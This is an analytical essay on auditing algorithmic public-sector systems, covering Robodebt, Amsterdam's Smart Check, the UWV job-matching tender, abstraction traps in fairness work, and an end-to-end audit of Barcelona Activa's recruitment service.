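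According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a class action settlement, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The other 52,000 or so paid nothing. In Feinberg's terms, the government wronged everyone it unlawfully claimed money from, whether or not it also harmed them.

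Social security law required the department to consider what a person actually earned each fortnight. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) recounts a royal commission's findings that officials knew this requirement was a problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, two ministers received a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required.

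A tester who compared the software with its specification would have passed it, which supports the case for auditing policy. But a policy audit was not the only way to find the harm. An auditor who compared the averaged figures with a few hundred people's payslips would have found the errors without reading any law. The legal advice was needed to learn that the government had no right to make such claims and that officials had been warned from the start.

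Robodebt is also hard to place on Marr's levels. Recovering genuine overpayments is a reasonable goal, and averaging is a formula, so the fault could belong at the computational level. Kasirzadeh and Klein say the same of the health software that Obermeyer's team audited, which used a bad proxy for a reasonable goal. But ministers also wanted savings. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the royal commission found that pressure for savings passed down through management. If savings were the real goal, averaging served it well, and a more accurate formula that raised fewer debts would have looked like a failure. An auditor would have to read briefings and budget papers to decide which goal guided the officials.

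Such papers can be hard to get. In 2021, the judge who approved the first settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants returned to court, now alleging that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In June 2026, the court approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million agreed in 2021.

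### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Robodebt, officials ignored warnings. Amsterdam did almost the opposite when, in 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications should be investigated. Caseworkers already made this choice, and more than half of the investigations they opened found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors.

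Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a project that followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can easily inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and consulted academics, data protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte.

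The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it judged fairness by the *false positive share*, the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. In the first model's test results, the share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Engineers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to people with Western nationalities who had deserved investigation and people with non-Western nationalities who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the link the model had learned between wrongdoing and traits that are more common among non-Western applicants.

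| Who made the choice | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed one. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about half a million euros.

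Engineers removed a bias, and the bias that later appeared ran in the opposite direction. This does not prove the Ethical Gravity Thesis, which implies that if the engineers had inherited a prejudice against migrants, that same prejudice would return. The institutional argument does not explain the result either, because nobody had undone the reweighting. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was probably too low, since problem cases were much rarer among real applicants than in the training data, but it found the reversal harder to explain.

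Objections to the project's purpose give the thesis more support. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others, gave the city feedback for about six months, which led the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022, two months before the first tests showed bias, the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council doubted that anyone should have to bear this burden, and reweighting could not resolve that objection because equalising the false positive share only changes how the burden is divided between groups.

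Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to benefits who had not applied. Such a model could use similar methods and would also make mistakes, but a false positive might mean an unnecessary letter, while one from Smart Check could lead to demands for bank statements or a visit from an investigator.

The purpose stayed the same after the city cancelled Smart Check. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, with the biases the city had already measured. The city may have had little freedom to do more because, according to its spokesperson, the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish". An auditor who examined only the city's own policy would have missed that constraint.

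### Can evidence count against the thesis?

Kasirzadeh and Klein allow for isolated cases in which a lower-level change solves a higher-level problem, provided that such cases are neither frequent nor robust. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any success as an exception or predict that it will not last. Kasirzadeh and Klein offer a handful of examples but do not count how often such cases occur. A fair test would start with a sample of harmful policies, follow every attempt to soften them through lower-level changes and record how many lasted.

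The bail research gives some reason to doubt that institutions correct deviations so reliably. Many Kentucky judges kept demanding money bail after the state advised against it. A court system that tolerates that much departure from a lenient policy may also tolerate departures from a harsh one. Judges in Dane County did often overrule the tool's harsher recommendations.

To keep the thesis testable, an auditor has to write down the goal before looking at the results. If we work out the goal from what people do, nothing they do can ever count as departing from it. For example, a defender could reply that Kentucky's judges were serving the courts' real goal, which was to avoid blame for crimes by people they released. That may well be true, but we can't use the judges' decisions to test it if we also inferred the goal from them.

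### Correction from above

Courts and regulators can change a harmful policy directly. In September 2019, Australia's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. That November, recipients started their class action and the government stopped raising debts based only on averages. It later cancelled the debts and refunded the money. These events are consistent with the view of Kasirzadeh and Klein, who include law in the functional level and deny only that people can reliably fix such problems from lower levels. They are evidence against the more pessimistic view that a harmful purpose will always survive.

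The correction took more than four years, though, and several earlier checks failed. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found the scheme consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who found it disheartening that four oversight bodies had failed to present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

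Courts can also correct only what the law forbids. If parliament had passed the legislation that the 2015 briefing called for, the worker in the example could have received the same bill for A$4,225 and had much less chance of overturning it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice. That would have exposed the contradiction in March 2015, but it would not stop a government from legalising a bad formula. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and usability, which might prevent that. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms under way protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm.

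### Influence from below

Kasirzadeh and Klein accept that lower levels constrain higher ones. If the fairest algorithm would take centuries to run, nobody can adopt it as policy. If a team can afford only free data sets and all of them are biased, a larger budget or better public data would widen its choices. An engineer can therefore help indirectly by making a better policy possible.

New tools can also make a worse policy possible. Before Robodebt, the department had used averaging "relatively seldom", according to the royal commission's report as quoted by LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. Automation let the department apply the method to hundreds of thousands of people, which made large savings look achievable. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". Selbst and colleagues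 treat this effect, in which a technology changes the goals of the system around it, as one of their five traps.

The influence was more benign in Amsterdam. The city measured its caseworkers' bias only to have a baseline for the model, and so learned that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

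## The case that harm arises from what is lost between levels

Australia's tax office assesses people by the year, so it did not need to know in which fortnight they earned their money. Robodebt's errors came from the lack of that detail, which the welfare department needed.

Some researchers conclude from cases like this that harm arises between levels rather than at any single one. People describe a problem for one purpose, leave out what that purpose does not require, and pass the description to others who need what is missing. An auditor who takes this view will look closely at specifications, contracts and data transfers, where one group hands its work to another, even if each group's own work looks fine.

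### Framing and portability

Selbst and colleagues call their five abstraction errors *traps* because researchers can fall into them even while trying to take context seriously. For each trap, they take a remedy from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other.

Selbst and colleagues define the *framing trap* as a failure to model the whole system over which a standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. Their example is a judge whose selective use of risk scores can undo a vendor's guarantee. The remedy is *heterogeneous engineering*, the sociologist John Law's term for planning for people and machines together. A mobile phone works only if there are also chargers, a network, a company selling access to it and bodies setting technical standards. Nobody can design for all of this, and the parts keep changing. Selbst and colleagues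 therefore ask designers to include at least one technical element and one social one, and to state what any claim of fairness covers. Designers can do this, but they still have to work out which social element matters, and a team that modelled the judges in a bail court could miss the defence lawyers.

The *portability trap* is a failure to understand that a solution built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers learn to value reusable code. Machine learning reinforces this habit, because predicting who will default on a loan and predicting who will reoffend can look like the same task, sorting people into two classes. Developers may then try to make fairness reusable too.

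Suppose two groups of applicants average 60 and 50 on a test with a pass mark of 60. If the test measures both groups accurately, a developer might reasonably use the scores as they are. If the groups are equally able and the test understates the ability of the lower-scoring group, the developer might add 10 points to that group's scores. An applicant from that group with 55 points fails under the first assumption and passes under the second. Each assumption is true in some places, but a tool keeps its developer's choice built in wherever people use it. Moving a tool from one court to another may be enough to cause problems, as the contrast between judges in Dane County and Utah suggests.

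For this trap, Selbst and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who uses the word *script* for a designer's assumptions about how people will use a product. Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa. The engineers had thought about electrical standards but not about how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Selbst and colleagues want developers to write down their scripts, including the uses they did not intend.

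Documentation of this kind is useful, but people can document only what they realise is relevant. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, describes an attempt by David Garlan and colleagues, reported in 1995, to build a system from components designed for reuse. Several components were written as if each controlled the main event loop, the part of a program that waits for events and determines what runs next. Their programmers had tried in good faith to document them, but had not known that this feature would cause a conflict.

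### The formalism trap

The *formalism trap* is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. The dispute over COMPAS showed part of the problem, since it was possible to prove mathematically that two measures of fairness conflicted, but not which one to prefer. Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the setting. In hiring, wrongly rejecting an applicant ends that person's chances, whereas an unnecessary interview takes only an hour of the employer's time. In a criminal court, wrongly labeling a defendant high-risk can keep that person in jail.

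They also argue that there may be no formula that captures fairness at all, and discrimination law is their best evidence. An American court does not decide a case solely on whether one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The employer can reply that its test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less. Two employers with the same ratio of 0.67 could therefore get opposite verdicts. Likewise, an employer may fire someone for poor work but not for their race, although the person loses the same job either way.

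A defender of metrics can reply that a measure can be useful without capturing all of fairness. Repeated tests of face-analysis software measured little more than error rates, and the software improved. Selbst and colleagues can accept this because they do not ask researchers to give up mathematics, only to treat each definition of fairness as a solution to a particular group's problem and to ask whose problem it is.

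Selbst and colleagues base this advice on work by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker on how new technologies settle into a standard form. At first, different groups want different things from a technology. Eventually the influential groups consider the problem solved and move on, even if nobody has found the best solution. Pinch and Bijker call this *closure*. With fairness, developers might declare success as soon as a tool satisfies a formula, while the people it scores have had little say. Selbst and colleagues suggest keeping the question open for longer and working with advocacy groups or the people affected. For risk scores, they also propose giving defence lawyers a formal opportunity to contest the result before the judge.

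### Ripple effects and solutionism

A designer falls into the *ripple effect trap* by failing to anticipate how a new tool could change the behaviour and values of the people around it. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference by a private company. Criminal punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score is mainly relevant to one, keeping dangerous people away from the public. Judges who see a number only for that purpose may give that purpose more weight. Defendants can also react. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. If defendants learn to lie about this, a model that relies on honest answers will become less accurate.

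Ripple effects also occur in ordinary software. *Correctness, confidence, and context* describes a program that measured wafers, the thin discs used to make computer chips. The program collected some data only for internal use, but other users came to depend on that data and complained when the developer changed what the program collected. A repair can also do damage. If a gauge reads 2 units too high and its users have learned to subtract 2, fixing it will make their results 2 units too low, even though the repaired gauge would pass a test.

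Selbst and colleagues think designers can prepare for ripple effects by learning from well-documented patterns. For example, groups often use a new technology to strengthen their position. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians were already competing for power, and the scanners gave them something new to fight over. Designers can also run pilot studies and consider what might happen if circumstances change. For instance, after a local election, officials might keep more people in jail using a tool meant to reduce jailing.

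The *solutionism trap* is a failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. Researchers who start with a tool and gradually add context may never ask whether anyone should build it. Selbst and colleagues recommend particular caution where people still disagree about what fairness requires, or where a setting is too complex to model. They propose comparing the tool with the existing human process and with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as a presumption of pretrial release for people charged with non-violent crimes. The human process does not always compare well, as the biases of Amsterdam's caseworkers showed.

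A designer who follows this advice would consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. The other questions arise only if the answer is yes. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies have a drawback: a tool that fits one court well will not transfer easily to another. Courts that now share a tool might each have to pay for their own.

Researchers have since applied the traps beyond the scoring tools for which Selbst and colleagues devised them. *Kaleidoscope Gallery* (2025), a study that used art to explore the ethics of generative AI, connects the formalism trap with participants' doubts about attempts to formalise ethical ideas. This is evidence that the vocabulary applies well to other systems, but it doesn't show that designers who know the traps build less harmful ones.

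### Misabstraction

Selbst and colleagues wrote mainly for technical researchers, but De Troya and colleagues argue that managers, procurement staff and regulators also make abstractions. UWV's tender for a matching tool covered much of the social setting, including the work of its staff and the handling of personal data, yet it left out something important in each of the four frames. Advice to "consider the context" is therefore not enough, because people also need to know which parts to consider.

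De Troya and colleagues use the term *misabstraction* for a representation that causes problems in use because it omits critical context. A misabstraction arises in two stages. People first simplify a situation so that designers can work on it elsewhere. Later they bring the finished product back to the original setting, where the omitted details still matter. If the product disrupts connections the old arrangement depended on, de Troya and colleagues call the damage *contextual fracture*. For instance, a caseworker might learn about a client's circumstances by talking to them. If a matching tool reduces those conversations, the caseworker loses a source of information that nobody thought to list as part of the old system.

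To analyse a misabstraction, someone identifies five things:

1. the frame in which the omission occurs;
2. the contextual factor that is missing;
3. the resulting mismatch between the designers' understanding and the place of use;
4. the limitation in the product that causes trouble there;
5. the consequence, which may be a harm, hazard, wrong or friction, including any effects in other frames.

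The table applies these steps to the UWV tender.

| Step | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Algorithmic | Operational | Organisational | Institutional |
| Missing factor | Criteria for evaluating matches | Caseworkers' need to understand matches | Jobseekers' need to contest unfair treatment | Non-discrimination law |
| Mismatch | UWV expects good matches, but the supplier has no standard to meet | Developers do not know what caseworkers need to see | Any existing complaints service has no link to the tool | UWV has a legal duty that it does not pass on to the supplier |
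| Limitation | A tool can meet the specification and give poor matches | Caseworkers struggle to identify and challenge bad matches | Jobseekers struggle to explain a problem, and staff to answer | The supplier need not test for bias or plan a response |
| Consequence | Some groups may lose more opportunities than others | Discrimination may go unreported | Harm may go without a remedy | Discrimination may continue |

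The third and fourth steps are important because they turn a missing paragraph into a claim that someone can check. A reader who notices that the tender has no quality standard can then ask what the supplier could deliver without breaking the contract, and may find that the contract allows a useless tool.

### From wrong to hazard to harm

When a program crashes, a programmer can often use a *stack trace*, a list of the functions that were running, to trace the crash back to its source. De Troya and colleagues propose a *sociotechnical stack trace* that follows an omission through the frames until it affects someone. Their main example is the missing reference to non-discrimination law.

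The problem begins in the institutional frame, where UWV's specification does not mention the danger of discrimination or the legal limits. They class this omission as a moral wrong. It leaves the supplier with no contractual reason to test for bias, which creates a hazard in the algorithmic frame, because the tool may have learned from biased hiring records and nobody has to check. The harm occurs in the operational frame, when a jobseeker sees fewer suitable vacancies and misses a chance of work.

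"Wrong" is a little loose here, because UWV had not yet treated any jobseeker unjustly by leaving a law out of a tender. Its failure to guard against a wrong is closer to a hazard. The trace is more useful for showing who could still intervene. UWV could add a requirement, the supplier could test for bias without one, or a caseworker could notice a pattern.

For the same reason, a trace can make harm look more certain than it is. A programmer's stack trace starts from a crash that has already happened, but this trace runs forward to a harm that may never occur. If an omission has a 50% chance of getting past each of three people, it will get past all three only one time in eight.

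De Troya and colleagues suggest that omissions often reflect power, because whoever writes a specification decides what counts. They wonder whether the tender covers security and privacy but not discrimination because staff were reluctant to raise a subject they might be blamed for. Alternatively, UWV may have had no ready-made document on discrimination to attach, whereas it had documents with version numbers on secure software and data processing. De Troya and colleagues studied the tender but not the people who drafted it, so their evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

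### What became of the matching tool

De Troya and colleagues describe the tool as not yet built. That was fair at the time of the tender in July 2021, though UWV was looking for a standard package and some of the software may already have existed. By the time their paper came out in June 2025, that description was out of date. The tender attracted only invalid bids, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. After negotiations, UWV signed a contract with the company 8Vance in March 2023 (TenderNed, 2023). UWV's revised project plan, *Herijkt Projectplan* (2025), describes 2024 tests of a stand-alone version with 10,000 anonymised profiles and about 6,000 vacancies. Caseworkers were not yet using the tool to advise jobseekers, so De Troya and colleagues had no harms to observe, but later documents allow some of their predictions to be checked.

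The prediction about quality has held up best. The Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, which reviews Dutch government IT projects, found in *Advies Bemiddelingsservice fase 1* (2026) that the requirements did not define how to tell whether matching was good enough, or how much improvement UWV expected. More than three years into the work, UWV had been unable to establish that the product met its needs. Its one comparison of matches from the old and new systems was too small and too poor to be reliable. UWV also knew too little about the algorithms to judge their quality from inputs and outputs. The council interviewed staff and visited the supplier, and it reached much the same conclusion as an analysis based only on the tender.

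The prediction about discrimination has fared worse. De Troya and colleagues thought that the omission left UWV "altogether unprepared" for discrimination by the tool. But UWV made a study of discrimination and bias a condition of putting the tool into use, and also planned a human rights assessment. It completed the bias study in early June 2025 but had originally scheduled it for March, so it was not reacting to their paper. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2026), the Dutch social affairs ministry, told parliament in March 2026 that UWV had examined bias and explainability and was fixing the problems it found, but did not describe those problems. Despite the omission, UWV had looked for the hazard before the tool reached most caseworkers, when a pilot with eight of them had just begun.

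The evidence on explanations is mixed. In its 2021 outline of requirements, *Bijlage 3 UTA PES PVE&W –hoofdlijn*, UWV asked for algorithms that it could explain in general terms to regulators and customers, and for a simple list of matching criteria for any customer who wanted one. De Troya and colleagues do not discuss these clauses, so the omission is smaller than their account suggests. They also say that caseworkers could send feedback to the supplier, but the outline gives this role to "labour-market specialists", who may be different people. A narrower version of their criticism still holds, because a general explanation of an algorithm does not show a caseworker why it matched a particular client with a particular job, and nothing in the outline clearly requires the supplier to explain that.

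Neither the council nor the ministry discusses complaints from jobseekers, so the fourth prediction remains open.

*Uitnodiging tot Aanmelding* (Aarden, 2021) invited companies to compete for five places on a shortlist and attached the requirements only "in outline", to give them an idea of what would follow. This is a further reason for caution about all four, because UWV may still have included a subject in the final specification that the outline does not mention. The council's review removes most of this doubt about quality.

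### An omission that was not on the list

De Troya and colleagues did not identify what may have been the most disruptive omission. The supplier's software matched people to jobs by skills, competencies and ambitions, while UWV's existing records described them by education, occupation and experience. In Floridi's terms, the supplier and UWV were working at levels with different observables. The council found that the requirements did not settle whether the tool also had to match on the kind of information in UWV's records. Yet the 2021 outline lists education and work experience among the matching criteria, so UWV may have lost this requirement between the outline and the contract, or may never have stated it clearly enough.

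The consequences were much as the theory of misabstraction would predict. UWV and the supplier had to agree on extra software to add skills to profiles and vacancies automatically. Adding the data took longer than expected, which contributed to a delay of about three months in the quality study. That study was a condition of using the tool, so caseworkers had to wait longer for the tool. This is a real case of contextual fracture, though it led to delay and expense rather than proven harm to jobseekers.

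UWV made a similar mistake with a cost estimate. A note to UWV's board reported that the contract would cost several times the €5–7 million estimated in 2021, because that estimate was based on maintenance costs. The figure was adequate for maintaining the old system but misleading as the price of a new one.

The five-step recipe can expose a mismatch like the one over skills, but it doesn't settle whether the tool or the way of working should change. Selbst and colleagues warn against moving a tool to a new setting without adapting it, but Adviescollege ICT-toetsing criticised UWV for altering a standard package when it could have adjusted its own way of working. The council mentioned a simpler alternative, in which caseworkers would enter skills and ambitions together with the client. That would have taken staff time, but it would also have preserved some of the conversation that De Troya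 and colleagues fear such tools will reduce.

### Which omissions are critical?

Every specification leaves out nearly everything, but most omissions do no harm. An omission counts as a misabstraction only if the missing detail was *critical*, and the surest sign of that is that its absence caused harm. After an accident, investigators can work backwards to the detail that mattered. Researchers have studied disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island for decades, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons for AI from them. Someone drafting a tender has to judge which details are critical before there is any accident to study.

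De Troya and colleagues depend less on hindsight about the tender because they first reviewed problems with earlier hiring and employment tools, including biased recommendations and caseworkers who were reluctant to disagree with a computer. The four omissions they identified closely resemble these problems, so the method is likely to catch familiar mistakes but much less likely to catch a difficulty peculiar to one project, such as UWV's missing skills data. They also analysed only one tender, did not test whether another team would have picked the same four factors, and did not count the omissions that turned out to be harmless.

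They concede that the method "won't necessarily surface all the contextual factors" that a design needs, but reply that it is a *reflexive device*, meant to help experts examine their own assumptions. In a large organisation, someone often knows the missing fact, but the people writing the specification do not know that they need it. A caseworker at UWV could probably have told the drafters that client records contained few skills. The reply therefore defends the method well as an aid to drafting. If a morning's discussion in 2021 had produced a usable definition of match quality, UWV would have been better off five years later. The reply defends the method less well as an audit, because two competent teams could reflect on the same tender and reach different findings.

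Including more context does not fully solve the problem either. The council found that UWV kept adding requirements to a system that was already more complex than necessary. De Troya and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how much to abstract.

The assessment of a system can depend on who is asked, and two proposals differ on whom to ask. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) would have a group of experts use the developers' documentation to list possible mismatches between a system and its place of use before it is deployed. The experts would also decide under what conditions each mismatch was acceptable. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) starts instead with the priorities of the people who adopt, use, govern and oversee a system, and turns those priorities into properties and outcomes that an evaluator can observe. It argues that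 without this step, evaluators may credit or blame a model for effects that come from workflows or incentives.

Experts might be quicker to notice that the supplier's data did not match UWV's, and caseworkers that they had less time to talk to clients. Seniority could matter as much as expertise. When the council asked people at UWV whether the project could meet its schedule, the more senior people were more optimistic. A group of senior managers would probably have listed fewer mismatches than one that included caseworkers and software testers.

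## Whether wider audits find harm that narrow audits miss

Four of the five views described so far imply that an auditor who examines only the software will miss harm. A wider audit takes longer and needs more access, so it matters whether this is true. Few people have tested it, partly because auditors have seldom looked beyond the software.

### Where auditors look

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. They screened 1,618 papers, most published between 2017 and 2023, and took the measures from 257 of them. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its outputs, 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs, and 16.2% the input data; some cover several parts. Only about 3% assess a full system,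 and most of those concern energy use or emissions.

Researchers study users more when measuring trust than when measuring fairness. Of the 84 measures of trust, 81 concern how people interact with outputs, whereas 321 of the 367 fairness measures assess the model or its outputs. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. About 73% of the measures had no explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

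Those are proposals for measurement, but actual audits are also mostly narrow. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, gathered 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, mostly by reading through conference proceedings. Their percentages imply that 212 papers audited a product, model or algorithm, 46 audited a data set and 64 discussed auditing itself. Only 15, about one in 18 of the papers that audited anything, were *ecosystem audits*, which examine the communities and settings around a system. The search left out economics and sociology, where much of the work on judges and recruiters appears, so wide audits may be more common than this suggests.

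Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched for audits of how a system's parts work together or how a system fits its surroundings. They began with 4,259 documents, about a third of them duplicates, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method, and about 20 applied an existing one. Even in this selected group, many treated a model's score as the system's score. For example, one paper that claimed to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer reported only measures of the classifier, such as its sensitivity.

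These counts show where researchers look, but they cannot establish what researchers would find elsewhere. Researchers may neglect some places because little goes wrong there. To find out, someone has to audit a whole process and compare the results with those of a narrower audit.

### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send each employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an *end-to-end audit* of this service, a type of audit that follows cases through every stage of a decision process, including the human stages. The data cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so someone considered for 30 jobs appears 30 times.

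| Stage | What happens | What the agency lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | A set procedure for reviewing its requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | A record of the terms |
| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | The matching method, and a record of the filters used |
| 5 | TalentClue returns some profiles | A record of the profiles it left out |
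| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | Written criteria, and reasons for each choice |
| 7 | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on the result |

The platform's filters include sex and age, so an analyst could exclude all women or everyone over 50 from a search, and the agency would have no record of it. TalentClue withheld its matching and ranking method, along with any fairness tests it had run, from both the agency and the auditor.

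Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a disparate impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even than the final hires.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
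| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The vacancies matched to women also had lower minimum salaries, averaging €16,492 against €17,639 for men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12, so women looking for work in low-paid industries does not fully explain the gap. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points between matching and shortlisting, and in 15 sectors it did not change significantly.

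Age made a difference too. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, men reached the shortlist in 13.3% of entries and women in 10.4%. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appeared in the data at any stage. Non-binary candidates reached a shortlist in 3.5% of their 285 entries, or about ten times, and Galdón-Clavell treats this result as only indicative.

### What the Barcelona comparison proves

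Galdón-Clavell argues that this system would have passed both an audit of the model's outputs and the kind of audit that New York City's law requires, and that such gaps between narrow and wide findings are "the rule, not the exception". But nobody audited the model, and the stand-in for a model audit was the share of women among people hired, which reflects the analysts' reviews and the employers' interviews as well as the software. Testing TalentClue itself would have meant running searches and comparing the profiles it returned with those it left out, and the auditor did not have the access to do that.

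The reassuring figure is based on the weakest records, because the agency did not systematically collect data on what happened after it sent out a shortlist.

The gap in shortlisting was fairly easy to find. Men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017 and 1.3 points higher in 2022, so an auditor who divided the entries only by sex and year would have seen it. The figures by contract type also suggest a gap, since women's overall rate could have equalled men's only if about nine-tenths of women's entries had been for part-time jobs. The decision to count hires instead of shortlists was the main thing that concealed the gap.

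Galdón-Clavell lists the mix of candidates, the platform's filtering and the analysts' choices as possible causes. The data cannot separate them because they include nothing on skills, work experience or detailed qualifications. Education levels, which the data do include, suggest a partial explanation. Candidates with higher education reached shortlists about 40% less often than high-school graduates, and women made up most of the candidates in several of those better-educated categories. If many vacancies were for junior posts, analysts may have passed over people who seemed overqualified. That could still be indirect discrimination, but it would need a different remedy from a biased ranking.

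Galdón-Clavell says candidates' own preferences can't explain the gap because analysts did the matching. But a chart in the same paper describes the salary bands as those of the role "applied to". If candidates could apply for particular jobs, differences in who applied might explain part of the gap.

Some of the numbers also need explaining. A complete absence of older people over five years looks more like a cut-off in the data than like discrimination, and Galdón-Clavell mentions this possibility. The paper reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, but also that men and women each have more than 240,000 entries, which together would be nearly all of the 497,000. It also reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU were forwarded to employers, but even one person would be 0.4%. The significance tests treat entries as independent although many concern the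 same person, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the firm whose method the audit applied, and recommends that agencies monitor their systems continuously with support from outside evaluators. Firms like Eticas could sell that support. An EU research project funded the audit, and the paper discloses most of its limits. Still, an independent team should repeat the analysis before anyone cites it as proof that narrow audits fail.

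### Widening a frame and splitting the data

An auditor *disaggregates* data by dividing the outcomes they already have into smaller groups, for instance by salary. They widen the frame by observing something that was outside it, such as the words an analyst typed into a search box. Both add observables, in Floridi's sense, but disaggregation adds detail about a step the auditor was already examining, while a wider frame brings in another step, person or rule. The Barcelona findings draw on both disaggregation and a wider frame.

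| Finding | What an auditor needs to see it | Does it take a wider frame? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in mid-salary and full-time shortlisting | Shortlists divided by sex, salary and contract | No |
| The gap among people aged 46 to 55 | Shortlists divided by sex and age | No |
| Salary gaps within sectors | Matches divided by sex, sector and pay | No |
| Nobody aged 55 or over | Figures for the city's labour force | Yes, slightly |
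| No record of search terms or reasons | Documents, or conversations with staff | Yes |
| The vendor's withheld matching method | A request to the vendor or the agency | Yes |

Finding nearly all of the measured disparities required only finer data. The findings that required a wider audit were mostly hazards, such as a sex filter that analysts could use without leaving a trace. This is a respectable result for the wide audit, because splitting the data further would not have revealed that nobody kept the search terms. The missing search terms also explain why the auditor could measure disparities but not find their cause.

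An audit that covers many stages of a system can still miss harm that builds up over time. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that audits usually examine single episodes, such as one job search or one credit application, and so miss discrimination that accumulates over a lifetime. The Barcelona audit covers seven stages but calculates its rates per entry. A jobseeker whom analysts passed over 40 times in five years counts as 40 separate events, so the published rates would be the same if 40 people had each been passed over once.

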